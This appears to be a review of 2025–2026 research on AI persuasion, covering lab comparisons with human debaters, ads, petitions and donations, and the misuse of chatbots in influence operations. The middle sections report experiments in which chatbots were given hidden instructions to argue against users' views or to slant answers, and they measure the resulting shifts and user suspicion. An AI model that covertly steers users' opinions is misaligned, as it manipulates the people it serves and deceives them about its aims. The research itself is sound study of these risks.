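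The researchers found no sign that the averages hid a few brilliant persuaders. In the first two experiments, the best human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI's average. That estimate is conservative, because no group of persuaders averaged more than about 25 conversations per person and the statistical model pulled individual results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 individual results were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance could produce.

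The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its advantage was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the position, who also had more room to move towards it.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for a second experiment to see whether they could improve by studying the AI, as chess and Go players have by studying programs that beat them. Of those invited, 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI, read its instructions and looked through their old conversations, with data on how far each had shifted the other person's view. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place.

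The debaters then wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second. The debaters' gain accounts for 1.0 point of that drop, and a weaker AI result accounts for the other 0.9.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

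The slower version of the AI used the same model and did no better than the debaters. This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in the time available, and it counts against the idea that the AI was unusually good at choosing words or reading people. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot say which mattered more. Either could have helped, since long messages contain more arguments and instant ones leave less time to think of objections.

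Hackenburg and colleagues believe persuasiveness depends on the number of claims made. The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

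This explanation seems incomplete. The debaters' claims rose by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, from roughly 3 per conversation to fewer than 5. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters did after that rise, but was no more persuasive. Either each human claim is more persuasive, or people persuade partly in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so accuracy seems to matter less than quantity. Participants were also bad at telling when a partner was making false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

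### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Political advertisements reach far more voters than champion debaters do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with political advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They measured the share of people who took the persuader's side, so their results, in percentage points, are not comparable with the scale points in the expert comparison.

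In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. Compared with an unrelated video, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

A second comparison, on whether to raise the minimum wage to $15, failed because the advertisement appeared as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate from an earlier study, which had found an effect of 9.7 points. They reduced this to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points was larger than either figure, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

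The chatbots also had much more time. A typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. Reading the chatbot's words would take about two and a half minutes at an ordinary speed, and participants also needed time to think and type. The advertisement may have been more persuasive per minute, but that comparison favours the advertisement, because a ten-minute video would not have ten times the effect of a one-minute one. A better test would give people a video or article that takes as long as the conversation.

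The second experiment had no advertisement and used three newer models along with Grok 4 from the first experiment. The models argued against each participant's existing view on one of the same two issues, with or without the instruction to use information.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information | Overall effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
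| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

These figures have margins of error of 5 to 11 points, largely because results varied between issues and between sides of the argument. The gap between the top and bottom models is clearer on the minimum wage alone, where Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a margin of error under 3 points. An earlier Claude model also ranked highest in the first experiment.

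The ranking still depends on the task. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 had the highest estimate. Grok 4 came last here, but in the experiment on promoting conspiracy theories it raised belief almost as much as Claude did. The same model can therefore look fairly safe or unusually persuasive depending on which instructions an evaluator uses.

Chen and colleagues copied the information instruction from the 2025 British study, but it made no difference overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. In the first experiment, it had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. All the AI persuaders in the expert comparison had an information instruction, so some of them might have done better without it.

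To look for a reason, Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. GPT-5 with the plain instruction often urged people to do something, such as call their state representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging. Citing sources and numbers was not clearly associated with opinion change. But a chatbot may urge action because the person has already started to agree, so the urging may not have caused the larger changes.

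### Signing petitions and giving money

People's opinions can change without their actions changing, and vice versa. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and electoral reform. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

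The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, they raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Average support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting petition signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. The rankings probably differ because the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Supporters have little left to learn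 about the cause and may only need encouragement to sign.

The researchers also report that the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The contrast between supporters and everyone else is more informative, though it comes from an exploratory analysis.

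Unlike the petition experiments, the fourth experiment in the expert comparison included human persuaders. It measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

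| Persuader | Extra donation per person, compared with an unrelated chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

Claude's conversations raised about three times as much as the canvassers' did, though the wide interval for the canvassers makes that ratio uncertain. The 14.7p difference came partly from more people giving and partly from larger gifts. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than setting up the monthly payment that many charities want their fundraisers to secure.

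### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people answered, typically ten months after their conversation.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

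The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The human effect was no longer detectable, but the interval includes a small effect. The AI's effect had fallen to 14% of its original size and the humans' effect to 5%, though both percentages are uncertain because the remaining effects are so small. In the 2025 study, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so opinions seem to keep drifting back for more than a month.

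The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but its result is still evidence against two objections. A difference ten months later would be surprising if participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI's effect also did not fade faster than the human one, as it probably would have if the AI had simply overwhelmed people with text before they could think.

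The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give. Neither the canvassers' conversations nor Claude's had a detectable effect on that choice.

### Typing to strangers

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, summarises the expert comparison as showing that the best AIs out-persuade the best humans researchers can find. The experiments support this for typed conversations between strangers, a format that favours chatbots because people type slowly. The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute. People normally speak at around 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast, and a chatbot could not talk much faster than that and still be understood.

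If AI is more persuasive because it produces more text, its advantage should shrink in spoken conversation. Nobody has tested this against skilled human speakers. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about feminism, but they compared versions of the model with one another. Meeting in person might also help human persuaders by building rapport, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening did not increase persuasion.

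The platform also slowed the human persuaders down by preventing them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but campaign workers who text voters can use prepared paragraphs. With enough of these, a debater could send messages as long as the AI's.

Most persuasion in everyday life comes from people we know. A friend or family doctor has a reputation with the listener and can return to the subject later. The canvassers in these experiments had neither advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience already trusts. They also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested.

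The participants had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour, so both the human and AI persuaders had an attentive audience. That makes the comparison fair, but the results overstate how much either could persuade people who are free to ignore them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a field experiment in which one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use shifted them by 0.034.

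## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use?

A survey experiment guarantees that a persuasive conversation takes place. In everyday use, people mostly ask chatbots about topics other than politics, so a company that wanted to change its users' political views would have to wait for politics to come up or raise it itself. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to measure how much such a company could change those views without telling users it was trying to.

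### A chatbot with a hidden goal

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot they used offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations, and ran on either DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could import their preferences from another chatbot they already used. They had at least four weeks to get used to the new one before the experiment began.

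The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the system prompt contained a confidential instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The chatbot could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it was relevant, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of UBI.

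Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have settled views about it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also have a motive to promote UBI, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive has studied it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

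The table shows changes towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first two rows combine three questions about guaranteed income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share supporting or not supporting $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

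The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which tests for change only in the direction they predicted. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

The tenfold difference is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas the covert group had met the arguments at various points over the previous eight weeks. In the 2025 British study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, still four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.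 Nobody therefore knows how long either effect lasted.

### Why so little changed

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. These changes nearly doubled exposure, but 40% of the group still finished the experiment without the chatbot ever mentioning UBI to them. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

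Some mentions were also too hedged to count as arguing for the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who heard that side argued at least once by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations, and multiplying the two gives the overall effect:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.034 standard deviations (the small difference is rounding)

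The researchers obtained 0.068 by dividing the overall effect by the share of people reached, so this is not an independent check. The division is valid only if the instruction did not change the minds of people to whom the chatbot never argued its assigned side.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. If the people reached had changed as much as those in the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Incomplete reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and it shrank by another factor of five because the argument was less persuasive to the people it reached.

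The arguments were probably weak because they were brief and scattered. In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised UBI, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw the assigned side argued at all saw it in an average of 2.7 conversations, or roughly 150 words in total. That is not far short of the open conversation, but the words were spread over weeks and embedded in answers about something else. Nobody had to respond to the arguments, and the chatbot could not follow up an objection.

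The effect may also have faded over time. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for all participants. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.087. These comparisons are only suggestive, because participants' own use of the chatbot determined who had a recent opening.

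Velez and colleagues found no larger effect on the views of people who were exposed to more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would provide. They then compared the third of participants with the most predicted openings, who had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, with the third with the fewest, who had 0.78. Because the groups differed by only about one brief argument per person, this is a weak test of repetition and does not rule out a larger effect from dozens of arguments.

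In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about UBI moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The models were less persuasive under the covert instruction because it was meant to avoid suspicion.

### What users noticed

Even with this restrained instruction, the covert group felt more strongly than people using the ordinary chatbot that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it was biased (by 0.12). They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation had much larger effects on the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade (an increase of 1.55 standard deviations) and that it was biased (1.28).

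Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a commercial penalty for covert persuasion, and that a more forceful attempt would be easier to detect. The evidence for the penalty is thin. Trust in the service did not measurably fall, and participants exposed to covert persuasion sent about as many messages as the other groups. But the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so message counts are a poor guide to whether annoyed users would have left. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

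A suspicious user may be harder to persuade as well as more likely to leave. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to believe it was, and the chatbot then persuaded them less. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. A company trying to move users to the left might therefore have the most trouble persuading Republicans, the people it most wanted to reach.

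### From a few users to a whole electorate

The reasoning about exposure applies to any attempt to change public opinion:

average shift = share of people reached × shift among those reached × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose a persuasive chatbot reaches 5% of voters, raises support for a candidate among them by 10 percentage points, and 40% of that change lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is 0.05 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.2 percentage points, or 20,000 people in an electorate of 10 million. If all of them switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 40,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

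The shift must be the one among people the chatbot reaches, who may differ from those in experiments. Velez and colleagues expect political conversations to come mainly from users who follow politics closely, and such people seldom change their minds. The formula also leaves out indirect effects. Someone persuaded by a chatbot may persuade a friend, or may be won back by an opposing campaign.

Small effects are normal in political campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2018) assembled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits to voters, and found minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of message, sender, audience or timing. Velez and colleagues compare their covert effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale to the effect of such advertisements on how favourably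 people view a candidate.

That comparison probably overstates what the same chatbot could do in an election. The advertisements were about presidential candidates, whom people already knew a lot about, while UBI was chosen because people had few fixed views on it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much cheaper AI can make persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of roughly a quarter to a half seems modest for a technology that produces arguments almost for free, but the estimate includes the price of reaching people, which does not fall when messages become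 cheaper to write. However, a company that already has millions of users does not have to buy their attention.

### How often people ask chatbots about politics

The first term of the formula depends on how many people discuss politics with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

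Velez and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own service, where about 0.7% of 202,521 conversations concerned the midterm elections. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%, so UBI offered more openings than most political issues would have.

Conversations about elections rise sharply when people are about to vote. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But requests for help comparing options or choosing between them were much more common in contests that attract little attention, such as judicial elections and ballot measures.

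Users already preferred information over advice in 2024. Anthropic found that in about two-thirds of election-related conversations during the week of that year's election, users asked Claude to analyse or explain political systems, policies or events. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data released by Anthropic, likewise found that users got information more than recommendations and sought more of it near elections. But some voters ask which candidate to choose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a case from the Los Angeles mayoral primary in which Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman.

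The share of conversations about a topic can be a misleading guide to the share of people who discuss it, as readers pointed out in the comments at Free Systems. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week and 0.51% of all conversations concern elections. If these are spread at random, about 5% of users will have at least one in a given week. If a few enthusiasts have five each, only about 1% of users will. Over a campaign of several months, the share of users who have had at least one could rise a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

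The company's figures also cover only Claude, whose users may differ from those of more popular chatbots. They leave out people who don't use chatbots but read AI-written summaries above their search results. AI's reach in an election is therefore probably larger than the share of election conversations suggests, but by an unknown amount.

### Slanted answers

When a user brings up a subject, a chatbot can try to persuade them by answering the question and leaving out one side. Velez and colleagues tested this over nine days in July, before their main experiment. They randomly assigned each participant's chatbot one of two confidential instructions about social media and mental health. One was to make the case for benefits, avoid volunteering any harms, and word web searches to return favourable evidence. The other was to give both sides roughly equal weight. The researchers then paid participants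 to discuss social media with the chatbot.

The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. That is about half the effect of the open conversation about UBI and two and a half times the effect of covert persuasion on the people it reached. The subjects and comparison groups differ, however. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically detectable.

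Participants became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, and less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Their support for banning under-16s from social media did not detectably change. So a slanted answer may change what someone believes about a subject without changing the policy they favour, at least in the short run. The pilot was not preregistered, and it paid people to discuss social media, which made exposure to slanted answers far more common than it would otherwise be.

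The slant can also come from training rather than an instruction. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who interacted with a politically biased model tended to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its bias. In such cases, it may be that nobody planned to persuade anyone, and the company may not know about the slant.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

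Writing assistants can influence people who are not looking for information. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations of their text from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The suggestions affected people's views as well as their writing, though the assistant never argued with anyone.

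*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on observations of people using such a tool. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they had reason to feel in control of the text. But the assistant determined which ideas they considered, and they spent their time evaluating its suggestions instead of developing their own. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, and its conclusions apply mainly to assistants with a definite slant. The mechanism resembles the selective use of true facts in arguments for conspiracy theories, except that the writers partly persuade themselves.

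A model can also affect public debate without changing the writer's mind. In the main experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinion on three political propositions as a rating, a few bullet points or a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned this into a finished paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their view. Writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor.

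Many of those paragraphs may have been accurate enough to leave alone. But when a person supplies only a rating, every reason in the paragraph comes from the model. When thousands of people send such text to newspapers, politicians or friends, readers may learn more about the model's usual arguments than about why the public holds its opinions. If the model also makes opinions sound stronger or more moderate than they are, readers will misjudge how divided people are. The reach formula leaves out these effects because it counts only people whom a chatbot persuades directly.

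### Attention as the limit

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the easy part of changing public opinion, and that getting people's attention and shifting views they already hold are harder. On this account, better models do little to increase political influence, because they improve only what happens after a person has agreed to listen. PsyPost reports a similar conclusion from Zhongren Chen's work on campaigns. Few people will talk with a political chatbot, which greatly limits what these chatbots can achieve for now.

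Recent elections support Simon's argument. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an earlier and longer version of it, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mainly reinforce existing habits and that most people will continue to follow little political news. A disengaged voter who ignores leaflets and news programmes can just as easily avoid politics when using a chatbot, by asking it about something else.

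Tadepalli argues from the lack of visible effects that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, says only that it probably does not, and considers AI's persuasive ability much less well understood than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch's more cautious claim fits the evidence better, since effects of the size in question would be almost impossible to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 percentage points in a closely divided electorate, a simple experiment would need nearly a million people in each group. Comparing election results with polls could not reveal such a shift. The lack of visible effects therefore rules out a dramatic change in how people vote, but not a smaller one that could decide a close contest.

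### When a small effect could matter

A very small effect can change who wins an election. In the 2000 US presidential election, a margin of 537 votes out of nearly six million decided Florida, and with it the presidency. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they estimated could matter in a close election. Their estimate for the yes-or-no question was 1 percentage point, and its confidence interval included both zero and a shift of more than 3 points.

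Each term of the formula could also be larger than in their experiment. More people are asking chatbots political questions, most often just before voting, when an effect has little time to fade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of voters ask a slanted chatbot about a ballot measure in the final days of a campaign, the answers shift support among them by 5 percentage points, and 80% of the change lasts until they vote. The total shift is then 0.20 × 5 × 0.80 = 0.8 percentage points. This is four times as much as in the earlier illustration, although the chatbot's effect on the people it reaches is half as large. The total therefore depends heavily on when people ask.

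Ballot measures and judicial elections combine several conditions that make influence easier. Voters know little about them, other campaigns may not reach those voters, and people are more willing to ask a chatbot how to vote. In the experiments on candidates covered earlier, the largest effect was on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Engaged citizens who discuss a presidential race with a chatbot may be hard to persuade, but they often have no opinion about a candidate for county judge.

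A company could also steer its users on many subjects at once. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that the main danger is large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, rather than psychological profiles of individual voters. This fits the finding that facts persuade more than personalisation does. A general slant to the left or right could affect every political answer, so the chatbot would not need to insert an unrelated policy into a conversation about someone's budget. One change to a system prompt would reach all users at almost no extra cost, whereas a campaign pays for each advertisement. However, a slant across many subjects would also give outside auditors more chances to notice it, and rival chatbots with different slants could partly cancel one another out.

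Velez and colleagues tested a restrained system prompt on one topic, so their result is good evidence that occasional hidden asides change little, but weaker evidence about slanted answers to people who ask how to vote. The July pilot comes closer to the second case, but it concerned social media instead of an election, and the researchers had to pay people to raise the topic. Nobody has yet randomised the slant of a chatbot's answers to voters who ask about a real election on their own initiative. Such an experiment would be hard to justify because it could change the election's outcome.

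## Who has used language models to manipulate opinion, and what did it achieve?

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Governments ran such operations long before language models existed, and they usually had to pay people to write the articles, posts and comments. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) argued that models could make this writing cheaper, which would let more groups run operations, including firms that sell propaganda to clients. Each group could also produce more text, vary the wording enough that it didn't look copied, and afford to talk with people one at a time. The writing might also improve, especially where propagandists knew little about their audience's language or culture.

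These predictions are mostly about producing material. An operation changes opinion only if people see the material and believe it, and cheaper writing doesn't guarantee either. The documented cases support the predictions about cost and volume fairly well, but contain very little evidence about what audiences came to believe.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Most case reports describe operations that already used AI, so they have no earlier period for comparison. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site began using an OpenAI model in September 2023 to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant, so its earlier articles provide a comparison.

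After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, which supports the prediction about volume. The researchers then ran a survey experiment in which Americans read articles from before or after the change. The later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This supports only a weaker form of the prediction about quality, because the articles did not become more persuasive.

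DCWeekly chose when to adopt AI, so new staff or money arriving at the same time could explain part of the increase. The survey participants were paid to read the articles, so the experiment could not measure how many people read the site or what those readers thought of it.

### How investigators rate reach

Investigators usually describe how far an operation has spread with the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In category 1, material stays within one community on one platform. In category 2, it typically appears on several platforms without catching on among real users. In category 3, it typically appears on several platforms and shows some sign of catching on. In category 4, conventional media carry it. Category 5 requires a response from a prominent person, and category 6 requires a change in policy or a call for violence.

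The scale measures where material spread, not how many people saw it or changed their minds. One politician's reaction can put an operation in category 5 even if few voters heard of it.

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that the first five operations OpenAI described, in May 2024, all scored low, with none rated above 2. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem, distribution.

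Some later operations spread further. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute's website listed UNICEF as a partner, but UNICEF denied this. Most posts drew few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of category 3.

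### Russian and Iranian operations on ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described its first category 5 case. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre there, and its local employees apparently did their research in good faith without knowing who employed them.

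The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. They also had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

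The category 5 rating came from an episode in Peru. The operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

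The press reports confirm that an event took place and that a politician reacted. The claim that a fake message caused it comes from the operators, who also took credit for things they had nothing to do with. Even if this claim is true, the trick needed one convincing email, which a person could have written. The highest rating OpenAI has given is therefore poor evidence that AI makes propaganda more effective.

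The Iranian operation relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It is unknown how many people read the articles. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 of them, but another of the invented journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that is open to anyone.

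Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. His comment is the best support among these cases for the prediction about quality, though it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles category 4 and the comments category 2, probably because the articles reached the audiences of existing outlets and the comments had no ready audience. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees this pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed. Some operators look for a ready audience elsewhere, such as the accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage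 an influencer who criticised the United States.

### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers nine influence operations that used Claude. The ratings are Anthropic's own.

| Who acted | What Claude did | Where the material went | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic, linked to a state-directed group | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
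| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Wrote plans, manuals and posts in several languages | Iranian and international platforms | 3 |
| Operator tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, profiles of critics and testimony for the United Nations | About 300 fake influencer accounts, among other channels | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh supporting the Awami League, a party out of power | Invented at least 300 news stories and 1,500 headlines | Videos on several platforms | 3 |
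| French advertising agency | Wrote articles and slanted real ones | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | 2 |
| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Built tools for targeting voters and running fake accounts | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Wrote posts and impersonated a real activist | The group's own broadcasters and social media | 2 |
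| One operator in Kenya | Wrote batches of 50 posts that looked spontaneous | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Wrote articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |

The range of actors fits the prediction that cheaper text would lead more groups to try to manipulate opinion. One person ran the Bangladeshi operation and another ran the Kenyan one, and Anthropic judges that the Iranian bodies would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office to produce their planning documents. But nobody has published the operations' budgets, so the saving is inferred from how few people did the work.

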